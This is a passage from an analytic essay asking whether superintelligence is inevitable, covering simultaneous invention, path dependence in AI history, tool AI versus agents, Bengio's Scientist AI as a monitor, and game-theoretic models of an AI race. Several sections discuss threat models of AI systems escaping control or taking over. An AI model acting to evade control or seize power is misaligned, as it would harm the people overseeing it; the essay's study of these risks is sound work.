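Drago also objects that the Mechanize essay narrows its claim. It begins with technology in general, but later says that prevention fails when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". If the only evidence that a technology offers such advantages is that somebody developed it, the claim is circular. It isn't circular for AI, because Barnett and colleagues name the advantage in advance: machines could do any task without waiting for a human worker. But then the argument depends on the incentive to build, and the tech tree adds little.

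### Most possible technologies will never exist

Nielsen raises a different objection. The techno-determinist view may be right low in the tech tree, but higher up the number of possible designs grows exponentially, so people will never invent most possible technologies, however long and hard they explore.

Proteins, for example, are chains built from twenty common kinds of amino acid. A chain of 100 has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 10^130, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Neither evolution nor engineers could try more than a minute fraction of these sequences.

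This refutes the slogan that whatever can be invented will be, if the slogan is about particular designs. Bostrom's conjecture is about capabilities, and many designs can provide the same capability. Evolution has tried almost none of the possible proteins, yet living things have several unrelated enzymes that break down starch. Kelly similarly thinks the electric light bulb was inevitable, since historians have counted 23 inventors of it before Thomas Edison, but that a bulb with a filament of carbonised bamboo was not.

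Whether Nielsen's argument applies to superintelligence therefore depends on how many designs would produce one and how easy they are to find. People might never find them if there are only a few, but if there are many and machine learning can search for them reliably, the size of the design space is no obstacle. The steady improvement of AI models supports the second view. Nielsen, who takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously, uses the argument mainly to show that ideas and institutions affect which technologies people develop. The argument is a better reason to think people can influence what kind of superintelligence they build than to think they will never build one.

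The details can matter a lot. During the Second World War, six teams in four countries separately derived the four-factor formula, which physicists use to calculate whether a nuclear chain reaction can sustain itself. Kelly takes this as strong evidence that the formula was inevitable at that time. But four of the teams mostly treated it as theory. Only two used it in their experiments, and one of those went on to make a bomb.

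### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

AI research now has its own examples of simultaneous discovery. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which dates from 1999. The hypothesis concerns the problem of deciding whether a set of yes-or-no variables can be assigned values that meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying all the combinations for n variables takes 2^n attempts, and the hypothesis held that no method could avoid exponential growth of this kind. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that both companies used the proof-checking program Lean to verify their results.

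The refutation matters for theory but will not speed up any real computation. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. This makes the coincidence more striking in one respect, because neither company can have been responding to customer demand for a faster program.

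The weaknesses in cryptography are a second case, less than six weeks later. According to the joint statement, researchers at the two companies found them separately, and they lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods or an exact timeline. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how close together the discoveries were.

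It is sometimes unclear whether one company had heard of the other's work. In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) discusses the dispute that followed over the human research behind the result. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with a researcher at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

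Even if neither company copied anything, they are only partly independent, like the lineages that evolved eyes. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and the two companies still share a city and the small pool of staff that Borretti described. They also train similar networks on much of the same text and choose from the same famous unsolved problems.

The discoveries of 2026 are therefore good evidence about what would have happened without one of the companies. If Anthropic had closed in 2025, OpenAI would still have refuted the hypothesis. The discoveries are much weaker evidence about what would have happened if nobody had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on large language models, because both companies depend on that spending. Mathematics also favours simultaneous discovery, since the flaws in the cryptography, unlike a superintelligence, already existed before anyone found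 them.

### Timing and refusal

When several teams reach the same result at about the same time, the most likely explanation is that something they all needed had recently become available. The date of the invention then depends more on when that happened than on any one inventor. For AI, the main thing needed is computing power, and its availability also depends on people's decisions. There were enough chips for GPT-4 by about 2020 because Nvidia had designed them and its customers had paid for them.

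Suppose five teams are trying to build the same technology, and each has an independent 10% chance of success in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds that year is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. If one team gives up on principle, the chance falls only to 34%. If all five give up and nobody replaces them, it falls to zero. The record of simultaneous invention suggests that important technologies usually have several teams behind them, so one inventor's refusal will seldom delay them for long. It does not show what happens when everyone able to build a technology agrees not to.

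Barnett and colleagues also assume that humanity will remain divided into rivals without a common plan. A civilisation that learned to make decisions together could choose which technologies to develop and in what order. Bostrom's definitions allow for this, because he counts institutions as technology, even Robert's Rules of Order, a manual for running meetings. If a reliable way of making and enforcing worldwide agreements is possible, it is surely an important capability, and the conjecture then implies that people will obtain it. The conjecture does not settle whether they will do so before somebody builds a superintelligence.

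Nearly all the inventors on the lists were trying to succeed. Bell and Gray both wanted the telephone patent, and von Ohain and Whittle both wanted their engines to fly. An invention that everyone had agreed to leave alone would not appear in a timeline of historic inventions, so Barnett and colleagues turn to nuclear weapons and human cloning for evidence about refusal.

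## How far the path of AI research has depended on particular decisions

Several people often invent the same thing at about the same time, but that doesn't show whether they could have taken another route or arrived decades later. Every frontier developer now trains large neural networks, yet for most of AI's history few researchers thought this was the way to build an intelligent machine.

Jedlička uses "path dependence" for the way past decisions and events narrow later choices, and "lock-in" for the processes that make a choice hard to reverse. People may have invested money in it or formed habits around it, or they may need to match what everyone else uses. Before the Civil War, American railways had more than twenty incompatible track gauges. The Union's victory helped to make one of them standard, though the country would have had railways whichever gauge won. Replacing the standard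 gauge now would mean rebuilding most of the network.

A decision about AI research can change how people build AI, when they reach a particular capability, or whether anyone ever builds superintelligence. A delay can also prevent superintelligence if people use the extra time to decide against building it. Nobody can rerun history, so any claim about what would otherwise have happened is a judgement.

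### Neural networks out of favour

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built perceptrons, early neural networks that learned to classify simple patterns. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs that a single-layer perceptron cannot compute certain functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. A network with two layers can, but few people then knew a good way to train one. American funders mostly backed symbolic AI instead, in which programmers write facts and rules for a computer to reason with.

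The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that the proofs came to be read as showing that researchers had to abandon neural networks because symbolic AI was then establishing itself and competing for resources. On his account, researchers could have interpreted the proofs differently, and they rewrote the official history after neural networks revived in the late 1980s. If he is right, researchers neglected neural networks more for institutional reasons than for mathematical ones.

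What more funding would have achieved is less clear. In a discussion of Liu's *The perceptron controversy*, one commenter gave the example of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s that needed about 2 × 10^13 operations to train. A special-purpose machine built from 1960s magnetic cores might have updated 10,000 weights 10,000 times a second and finished the training in two or three days. A computer engineer replied that this would have been a very expensive way to use the circuits of the time, because a neural network has to read every weight each time it produces an answer. The early successes also had little economic value; reading handwritten digits sooner, for example, would have saved the post office only a little money.

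With steady funding, people might well have had useful small neural networks ten or twenty years earlier. But large language models need far more computation. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations. The fastest computers of 1970 managed roughly ten million operations a second, so the same training would have taken one of them about a billion years. The loss of funding therefore probably delayed the method much more than it delayed anything like today's AI.

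### Chips built for games

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, lost out in this way for decades. By Hooker's account, researchers invented backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust each parameter, in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. But ordinary processors fetch data through one narrow channel and execute instructions mostly in sequence, while a neural network needs huge numbers of simple multiplications done at once.

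Engineers built specialized chips for neural networks around 1990. These chips had no mass market, and general-purpose processors were improving so quickly that they soon overtook most of the specialized ones.

Video games created the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations in parallel to draw a moving picture. In the 2000s researchers found that GPUs could also train neural networks. Hooker compares two experiments. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two such cores and four GPUs.

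If video games had not existed, film studios and scientists would still have wanted parallel chips, but they would have bought far fewer. Google's experiment suggests that a rich company could have trained deep networks anyway, at a much higher price. If the lack of cheap GPUs had made training ten times as expensive, and the cost of computing halved every two years, developers would have been able to afford any given training run between six and seven years later (2 × log₂(10) ≈ 6.6). This is only an illustration, since Hooker warns that it is hard to say whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Still, gamers probably had more effect on when modern AI arrived than most AI researchers did.

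### The image-recognition result of 2012

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a photo-labelling contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Alex Krizhevsky, a student of Geoffrey Hinton's in Toronto, had trained it on a computer with two Nvidia graphics cards. In the Computer History Museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public*, Hinton says that Ilya Sutskever, another student, thought they should do it, Krizhevsky "made it work, and I got the Nobel Prize". After AlexNet, almost all machine-learning researchers used neural networks, up from very few before.

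AlexNet needed GPUs, Nvidia's software for programming them, and the millions of labelled photographs in ImageNet. The Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* describes ImageNet and the Nvidia software as fairly niche developments, like neural networks themselves. ImageNet depended heavily on Fei-Fei Li, who spent more than two years on it while colleagues doubted its value. The project strained her research budget and her students' patience. "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data," she recalls in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

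If Krizhevsky had chosen another project, someone else would probably have produced a similar result within a year or two. A Swiss team was already winning smaller image contests with networks trained on GPUs, and deep networks were improving speech recognition at Microsoft, IBM and Google. Li would have been harder to replace, because few people wanted to do the work. But companies holding billions of their users' photographs would eventually have had reason to label some of them.

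### Transformers and the decision to scale

In the mid-2010s most language programs used recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time. In 2017 eight researchers at Google published the transformer, a design that compares all the words in a passage with one another at once. This uses more of a GPU's capacity, so developers could train much larger models in the same time. Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues had added the transformer's central mechanism, called attention, to recurrent networks for translation in 2014.

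Without the 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need", other researchers would probably have tried attention without recurrence before long, since they had the same chips and the same reason to use them fully. Recurrent networks also improve with scale. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that these networks matched transformers at predicting words early in a passage but fell behind later on. Language models would therefore probably have arrived without transformers, but at a higher cost.

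Chip design now reinforces the choice of transformers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware designed for them could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage and then repeatedly refines it. Hooker reports that capsule networks, an unusual design for computer vision, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. Researchers can weaken this lock-in, and *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, which would give manufacturers a market for it.

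OpenAI's main contribution was betting on larger language models. GPT-2, in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft then built larger models, reaching 17 billion within a year, and in mid-2020 OpenAI jumped to 175 billion with GPT-3. At the pace of the previous year, the others would have reached that size about a year later. That estimate may be too short, because their models were partly a response to GPT-2. Google had also built a capable chatbot by 2021 but did not release it until after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. OpenAI probably brought the present boom forward by one to five years.

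Rivals then caught up fast. Anthropic and Google took about a year to match GPT-4. OpenAI showed its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable one, including its parameters, four months later. Aguirre (2025) notes in *Keep the Future Human* that DeepSeek's release revealed no "special sauce" behind the gains from letting a model think for longer. This is good evidence that a method spreads quickly once somebody has shown that it works, but weaker evidence that the followers would have paid for the research to find out themselves. A company that declines to go first may therefore delay a technology more than one that drops out after the demonstration.

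These turning points changed how AI developed and how quickly, but probably not what it will eventually become. However, the people involved were choosing between methods or deciding how much to spend on one, not deciding whether there should be a superintelligence.

### What researchers could build instead

Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes a choice that would affect where AI research ends up. He distinguishes autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (working across many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing those tasks well). Humans are unusual in combining all three at a high level. Aguirre wants governments to stop developers from building machines that combine them at a superhuman level, partly by capping computing power. "Tool AI" could be strong in one or two of these, as long as people's control over it matched its ability.

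AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the standard example of a narrow tool. It can predict in minutes a structure that could take a laboratory months or years to determine, but it cannot do much else. It learned from well over a hundred thousand protein structures that scientists had worked out over decades. Many fields have no such collection, which limits how far people can copy this success.

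Bengio writes in *Introducing LawZero*, the announcement of a non-profit he founded, that AI research, "especially my own research", has long taken human intelligence as its model, including the capacity to pursue goals. He now questions whether that is wise. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a general-purpose tool, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals. It could help human scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and assist research on building superintelligence more safely.

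Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how its central part, the Predictor, should work:

1. Software rewrites the training data so that most sources appear as claims, such as "this person wrote that the bridge is safe". The Predictor then has to explain why people say things, and does not simply learn to talk like them.
2. Training moves the Predictor towards the probabilities that the data and its starting assumptions support. It never rewards an answer for what happens after somebody reads it, so the Predictor has no incentive to manipulate anyone.
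3. A guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it stays silent, and blocks the answer if the increase is too large. For example, if releasing the answer raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the odds rise about tenfold.

The paper proves that, on certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, because such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If a disaster required twenty particular errors, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of all twenty would be one in 10^20. Errors in a real network are not independent, so the proof needs assumptions about how training behaves and how rare dangerous Predictors are. The paper also sets requirements for rewriting the data but gives no finished algorithm.

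In Aguirre's terms, these systems compare roughly as follows.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | Superhuman at one task |
| Self-driving taxi | High | Low | About human at one task |
| GPT-4 as a chatbot | Low | High | About human at many tasks |
| Scientist AI, if it succeeds | Low | High | Possibly superhuman |
| Superintelligent agent | High | High | Superhuman |

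Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not mention autonomy, so a sufficiently good Scientist AI might count as a superintelligence. Bengio's programme would then change what kind of superintelligence people build, and it could even speed up the research. Aguirre wants to prevent superintelligence. In "The choice before us", the closing chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he calls its supposed inevitability "a choice masquerading as fate" and proposes holding AI's general ability at about the human level.

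### Whether agents will outcompete tools

Barnett and colleagues think the choice between tools and agents is a false one. In their example, a cleaner with a vacuum or a robotic arm still has to be in each room, but a thousand robots that clean by themselves can clean a thousand rooms with no workers. They argue that the same logic applies to virtually every job, so companies that sell only tools will lose.

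The argument rests on a real advantage. Aguirre himself writes that AI systems had remained tool-like largely because they were not competent enough to act alone. A system that is 97% reliable at each step of a twenty-step task will complete the whole task only about half the time (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54). The case for removing the human grows stronger as reliability improves.

A cleaning robot, however, is autonomous without being general or especially intelligent, so Aguirre's proposal would allow it. Companies could automate much work with many such machines without ever building a superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues could answer that training one general system is cheaper than training thousands of narrow ones, and the behaviour of frontier developers supports them, but laws can change the relative costs.

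Aguirre proposes strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, so their developers would pay for harm even if they were not negligent. More limited systems would be exempt. Suppose an agent saves a company $60,000 a year in wages but has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100,000 a year, so a developer that had to cover it could not profitably sell the agent for what it saves. Liability works less well for the worst disasters, because no company can pay for more damage than it is worth.

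Bengio and colleagues reply that, in scientific work, forming hypotheses and designing experiments do not require an agent. That would preserve much of the benefit, but people would still have to decide which experiments to run, which could become the bottleneck in the cleaning example.

Tools are easy to turn into agents. A program can ask a good predictor which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action and ask again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not prevent anyone from using the Predictor inside an agent. So even a safe design needs rules about how people use it.

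### The programmes in 2026

Frontier developers have moved towards general agents, the direction Aguirre warned against. Scientist AI has grown from a proposal into a funded project. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany. That is a large sum for a non-profit, but about a thousandth of the hundreds of billions of dollars that Borretti thinks it costs to advance the frontier.

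The project has also moved closer to agents. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the Predictor as a way to monitor frontier systems and says agentic extensions are part of the project's current research. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which an agent might propose a software patch and the Predictor would estimate the consequences before anyone installed it. This shift makes Scientist AI more likely to find users but less of an alternative to building agents.

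In October, Bengio (2026) published an open letter to researchers he had trained or who had learned from his work. He wrote that his work had helped lead to the present danger, that he had long played down colleagues' warnings, and that researchers who put safety first should leave the frontier companies. If Borretti is right about how few people can push the frontier, enough departures could slow progress, unless the companies found replacements.

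## The argument that if one developer stops, another will go on

An obvious objection to Bengio's appeal to researchers to leave the frontier companies is that somebody else will take their jobs. People say much the same about a company that closes its laboratory or a country that bans the research. This may be the most common reason for thinking that nobody can prevent superintelligence, and it assumes only that developers compete, without relying on a law of history. Fisher and Severini recount that Vernor Vinge made this argument as early as 1993, saying that the gains from superintelligent machines were so great that people would stop at nothing to build them first.

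### Amodei's five premises

Amodei gives his version in a single paragraph of *The Adolescence of Technology*. It has five premises:

1. The recipe for powerful AI is simple, so much so that it can "almost be said to emerge spontaneously" from data and computing power.
2. Rivals are close behind. If one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast".
3. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going.
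4. The prize is enormous, in money and in military power.
5. Nobody has a meaningful way to enforce an agreement to stop.

The premises that the recipe is simple and that rivals are close behind explain why one company's refusal would achieve little. The other premises extend the argument to a joint refusal by all the democracies. None of them rules out a joint halt that includes the authoritarian states. Amodei says only that he doesn't see how anyone could convince those states to join, which is much weaker than a proof that nobody could.

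The recipe is simple to describe, and knowledge of it spreads fast. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. But following the recipe is very expensive, and Amodei's own policy depends on this difference. He wants the democracies to deny autocracies chips and chip-making equipment, which would slow them down for a few years, and to use the lead to build powerful AI more carefully. This could not work if chips and equipment were as easy to get as the recipe. So the first premise is a good reason to think that secrecy will not prevent superintelligence, but it leaves open whether controlling chips and equipment could.

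Algorithmic progress weakens that kind of control over time, because the same capability takes less and less compute. But the leading developers make much of this progress, so it would probably slow down if they stopped.

There is good evidence that leading developers have close rivals, including the race to match GPT-4 and the simultaneous discoveries of 2026. If a company six months ahead of its rivals gave up, and they carried on at the same pace, the world would get superintelligence at most six months later. The delay would be longer if the rivals had been relying on the leader to show them what works. We can't infer from this what would happen if the rivals stopped too.

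Amodei thinks AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, and he calls the attraction of that prize a "trap" because it makes any restraint so difficult. But the value of superintelligence to whoever builds it depends on whether they can control it. Amodei himself thinks that powerful AI would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. A government that believed this would have to weigh everything it might gain against the chance that the AI would take over.

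### How competition can make technology look autonomous

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who went on to direct frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, published a more general account of competition and technology in 2015 and explained it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. He argues that when a new technology opens a door, military and economic competition "forces us through". He is responding to a well-known argument against technological determinism, that a new technology only opens the door.

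Suppose one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger. Other groups can ignore it for a while, but eventually the first group's advantage reaches them, and they must adopt the technology too or lose resources to those who have. Somebody decides each step, yet over the long run the technology seems to spread by itself. Dafoe thinks this explains why scholars who study single inventions closely tend to find choices, while scholars who study centuries find trends. He compares those who find trends to someone who notices that the tides follow the Moon but can't yet explain why, and he proposes competition as the mechanism behind the trends.

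Dafoe's main example is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa shoguns gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, and Japan did without firearms for roughly 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from the West. Dafoe overstates how completely Japan gave up guns, because its gunsmiths went on making some matchlocks throughout the period. Perry's arrival and its aftermath are well established, and they support his conclusion that Japan's choice lasted only as long as stronger countries let it.

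Competition works like this only under certain conditions. Those who adopt the technology must gain an advantage over those who refuse it, and must be able to reach them. The sea protected Japan for a long time, and Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubts that a country on the steppes of Asia would have had nearly as much freedom. The competitors must also lack an effective agreement to leave the technology alone. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined in the modern era, but thinks the fear of falling behind an adversary still strongly influences domestic politics.

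Unlike Perry's steamships, superintelligence does not exist yet, so the pressure comes from anticipating it rather than from anyone who has it. Dafoe calls this "vicarious selection", a term he borrows from a historian of aviation. Just as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel so that they don't have to learn from crashes, governments imagine what would happen if they fell behind, and act on that. They are acting on a belief about what superintelligence would do for its owner, and that belief could be wrong. If nobody could control such a machine, a country that built one would end up worse off than a country that did not. Ordinary competition would eventually eliminate a technology like that, but only if other countries survived the first failure.

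### Two games

Simple games show how much the choice to race depends on whether winning is worth having. Suppose two states must each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers in the table are payoffs, which measure how good each outcome is for the state making the choice.

| The state's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
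|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, when winning is a prize | 4 | 1 |
| Race, when winning is itself dangerous | 2 | 1 |

If racing alone gives a state 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better whether the rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each. A promise to hold back would not help, because each state would gain by breaking it. A penalty for racing would help if it lowered the racer's payoff by more than 1. If the states played the game repeatedly, the threat of future retaliation might also lead them to hold back, but superintelligence could give the winner such an advantage that there is no next round.

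*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds this structure in the usual argument for racing. One supporter the essay discusses puts the argument this way: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

If racing alone pays only 2, because the winner may lose control of what it has built, the game is an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma. Holding back is now better if the rival holds back, and racing is still better if the rival races. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Then

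average payoff from holding back = 3p

average payoff from racing = 2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p.

Holding back has the higher expected payoff when 3p is greater than 1 + p, or when p is above one half. A state that is 70% sure its rival will hold back expects 2.1 from holding back and 1.7 from racing. If it is only 30% sure, it expects 0.9 from holding back and 1.3 from racing, so it races.

The more dangerous winning is, the less trust the states need to hold back. If racing alone were worth 0, holding back would be better whenever p was above one quarter. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the real situation is a trust dilemma with very high stakes. It assigns a payoff of 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. Its printed table gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone, which would make holding back better for a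 state whatever its rival does. The paper's text requires these two numbers to be swapped. A state should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

### Models of the race

Real developers also choose how carefully to proceed. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race in which teams can gain speed by taking fewer precautions. Each of n teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team whose ability minus its safety level is highest builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

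Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, it raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team also adds the same tiny amount of risk in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. These effects balance when s × e / µ = 1/n, so

s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

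The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With µ set to 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these results:

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster, if nobody knows anyone's ability | Disaster, if everybody knows everyone's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Greater enmity between teams makes a race more dangerous, and in most versions of the model, adding teams does too. Surprisingly, a race also becomes more dangerous when teams have more information, because a leading team has more reason to cut its precautions if it knows a rival is close behind.

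In the model, if one of five hostile teams with no information drops out and nobody replaces it, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 75%, so one refusal helps a little. But the model assumes that somebody always builds superintelligence, so it cannot show whether refusals could prevent it.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give states the choice of a moratorium. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its superintelligence, which harms both sides equally. If it pauses, it takes full precautions but is less likely to win. The result depends mostly on C, the cost of losing control, measured in units where a safe win is worth 1. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest where small advantages matter a lot, their formulas give:

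| Cost of losing control (C) | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause |

So the states race if the harm from losing control would be only slightly greater than the benefit of winning. A government that thought losing control meant the end of its country could easily choose a number above 9.

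A gap between the states changes this. Under the same assumptions, if one state is far enough ahead to win an equal contest 88% of the time, it pauses whenever C is above about 1.4, whatever its rival does. The state that is behind keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, even if the leader has paused. This is a problem for Amodei's plan to build a lead and then use it to proceed more cautiously, because a bigger lead makes the leader more willing to slow down but may make the rival less willing.

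When the states in this model pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, but safely. The result is therefore an argument that self-interested states could agree to a delay, and it does not directly address permanent prevention. Roussel and colleagues also conclude that certainty about whether superintelligence is possible encourages racing. Their equations do not quite support this, because somebody always wins the race in the model. The variable they treat as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible instead measures how unpredictable the winner is.

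The model also has only two players, who choose once. Root (2026) analyses several versions of the game in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from the American research institute RAND, and reaches the compatible conclusion that adding risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman take two assumptions from people who favour a race: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. They argue that if both are true, a state that races would have to survive three dangers in turn.

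The first is war. To give one state a decisive advantage, a superintelligence would have to overcome the nuclear deterrents of that state's rivals. A rival that saw this coming would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres. It might not attack if it did not know about the project, but that contradicts the assumption that governments are informed, and a project of this size would be hard to hide. It might also hold off if it expected to win the race itself, but then the first state could not count on winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to escalate into war.

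The state might then lose control of its own machine. A system that could defeat the armed forces of a superpower could presumably defeat those of the country that built it. Rivals could keep up with slow progress, so a decisive advantage requires a very fast jump in ability, which leaves little time for testing.

Even if the machine obeyed the few people in charge of it, they would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over others. Katzke and Futerman point out that this would make a coup far more likely to succeed. An American project meant to protect liberal democracy from China could therefore end liberal democracy in the United States.

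They give no probabilities, but the combined risk is large even if each danger is moderate. A state with an 80% chance of getting past each one would get past all three only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51), and it would still have to win the race.

This argument works well against a government that races for military dominance, but less well against a company that races for revenue or a government that expects AI to strengthen its economy gradually. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, questions whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and Roussel and colleagues consider its challenges important. Without such an advantage, rivals would have less reason to start a war, but there would also be less reason to race, because coming second would be less of a disaster.

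### The case for racing

Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Roussel and colleagues report that after tens of thousands of people called for a ban in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that the United States would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it stopped alone.

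Neither statement refutes the assurance game, in which a state that holds back alone also gets the worst result. People who favour racing have a better reply: an assurance game requires both sides to see the danger. Suppose that racing alone is worth 2 to the United States, because Americans fear losing control, but 4 to China, because its leaders are confident of keeping control. China then races whatever the Americans do, so the United States does best by racing too. Even if an American government thinks there is only a 60% chance that China's leaders see the game that way, it cannot put the chance of Chinese restraint above 40%, and with the payoffs in the table it should race.

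Katzke and Futerman argue that whether China builds superintelligence depends on what it expects the United States to do. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control and destroying humanity. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it does not, and regards that as equally bad. A government that cares only about national survival will go ahead at those odds. If an agreement with some means of checking compliance brought the chance of China building it below 10%, the same government would hold back.

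### What China is aiming for

Chinese companies talk about superintelligence. Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards it and more than $53 billion of investment. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI.

The government's published aims are different. Its 2017 plan was for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, called for attention to "general artificial intelligence" and to preventing risks, though the Chinese phrase can mean general-purpose AI as well as AGI. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about getting factories, hospitals, schools and government offices to use AI. Its main targets are for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China also signed the Bletchley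 Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from frontier AI.

These documents suggest that China's leaders had not publicly made superintelligence a national goal by late 2025. They could have a secret programme. Even without one, a government that wants AI in every factory will pay for many of the chips and engineers needed to build a superintelligence.

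Amodei's third premise also concerns what China would do if the democracies stopped, and no one has observed that. A state will race against a racing rival in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, so China's present efforts are compatible with a government that would never stop and with one that would gladly stop if the United States did too. The Chinese government can stop its own companies. In 2021 it banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, which wiped out most of a very large industry within months. China's response to an American offer to hold back, with a way for each side to check on the other, would reveal more about its intentions than more evidence of Chinese investment.

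### When believing in inevitability helps to bring it about

Whether it matters that people believe superintelligence is inevitable depends on which of the two games the states are playing. In the assurance game, a state holds back if it is 70% sure that its rival will. Suppose its leaders then become convinced that superintelligence is inevitable. The rival is a likely builder, so they lower that estimate to 30% and start to race. If the rival's leaders reason in the same way, both states race and get 1 instead of 3. Superintelligence then arrives because both sides believed it would, although neither made a mistake in reasoning.

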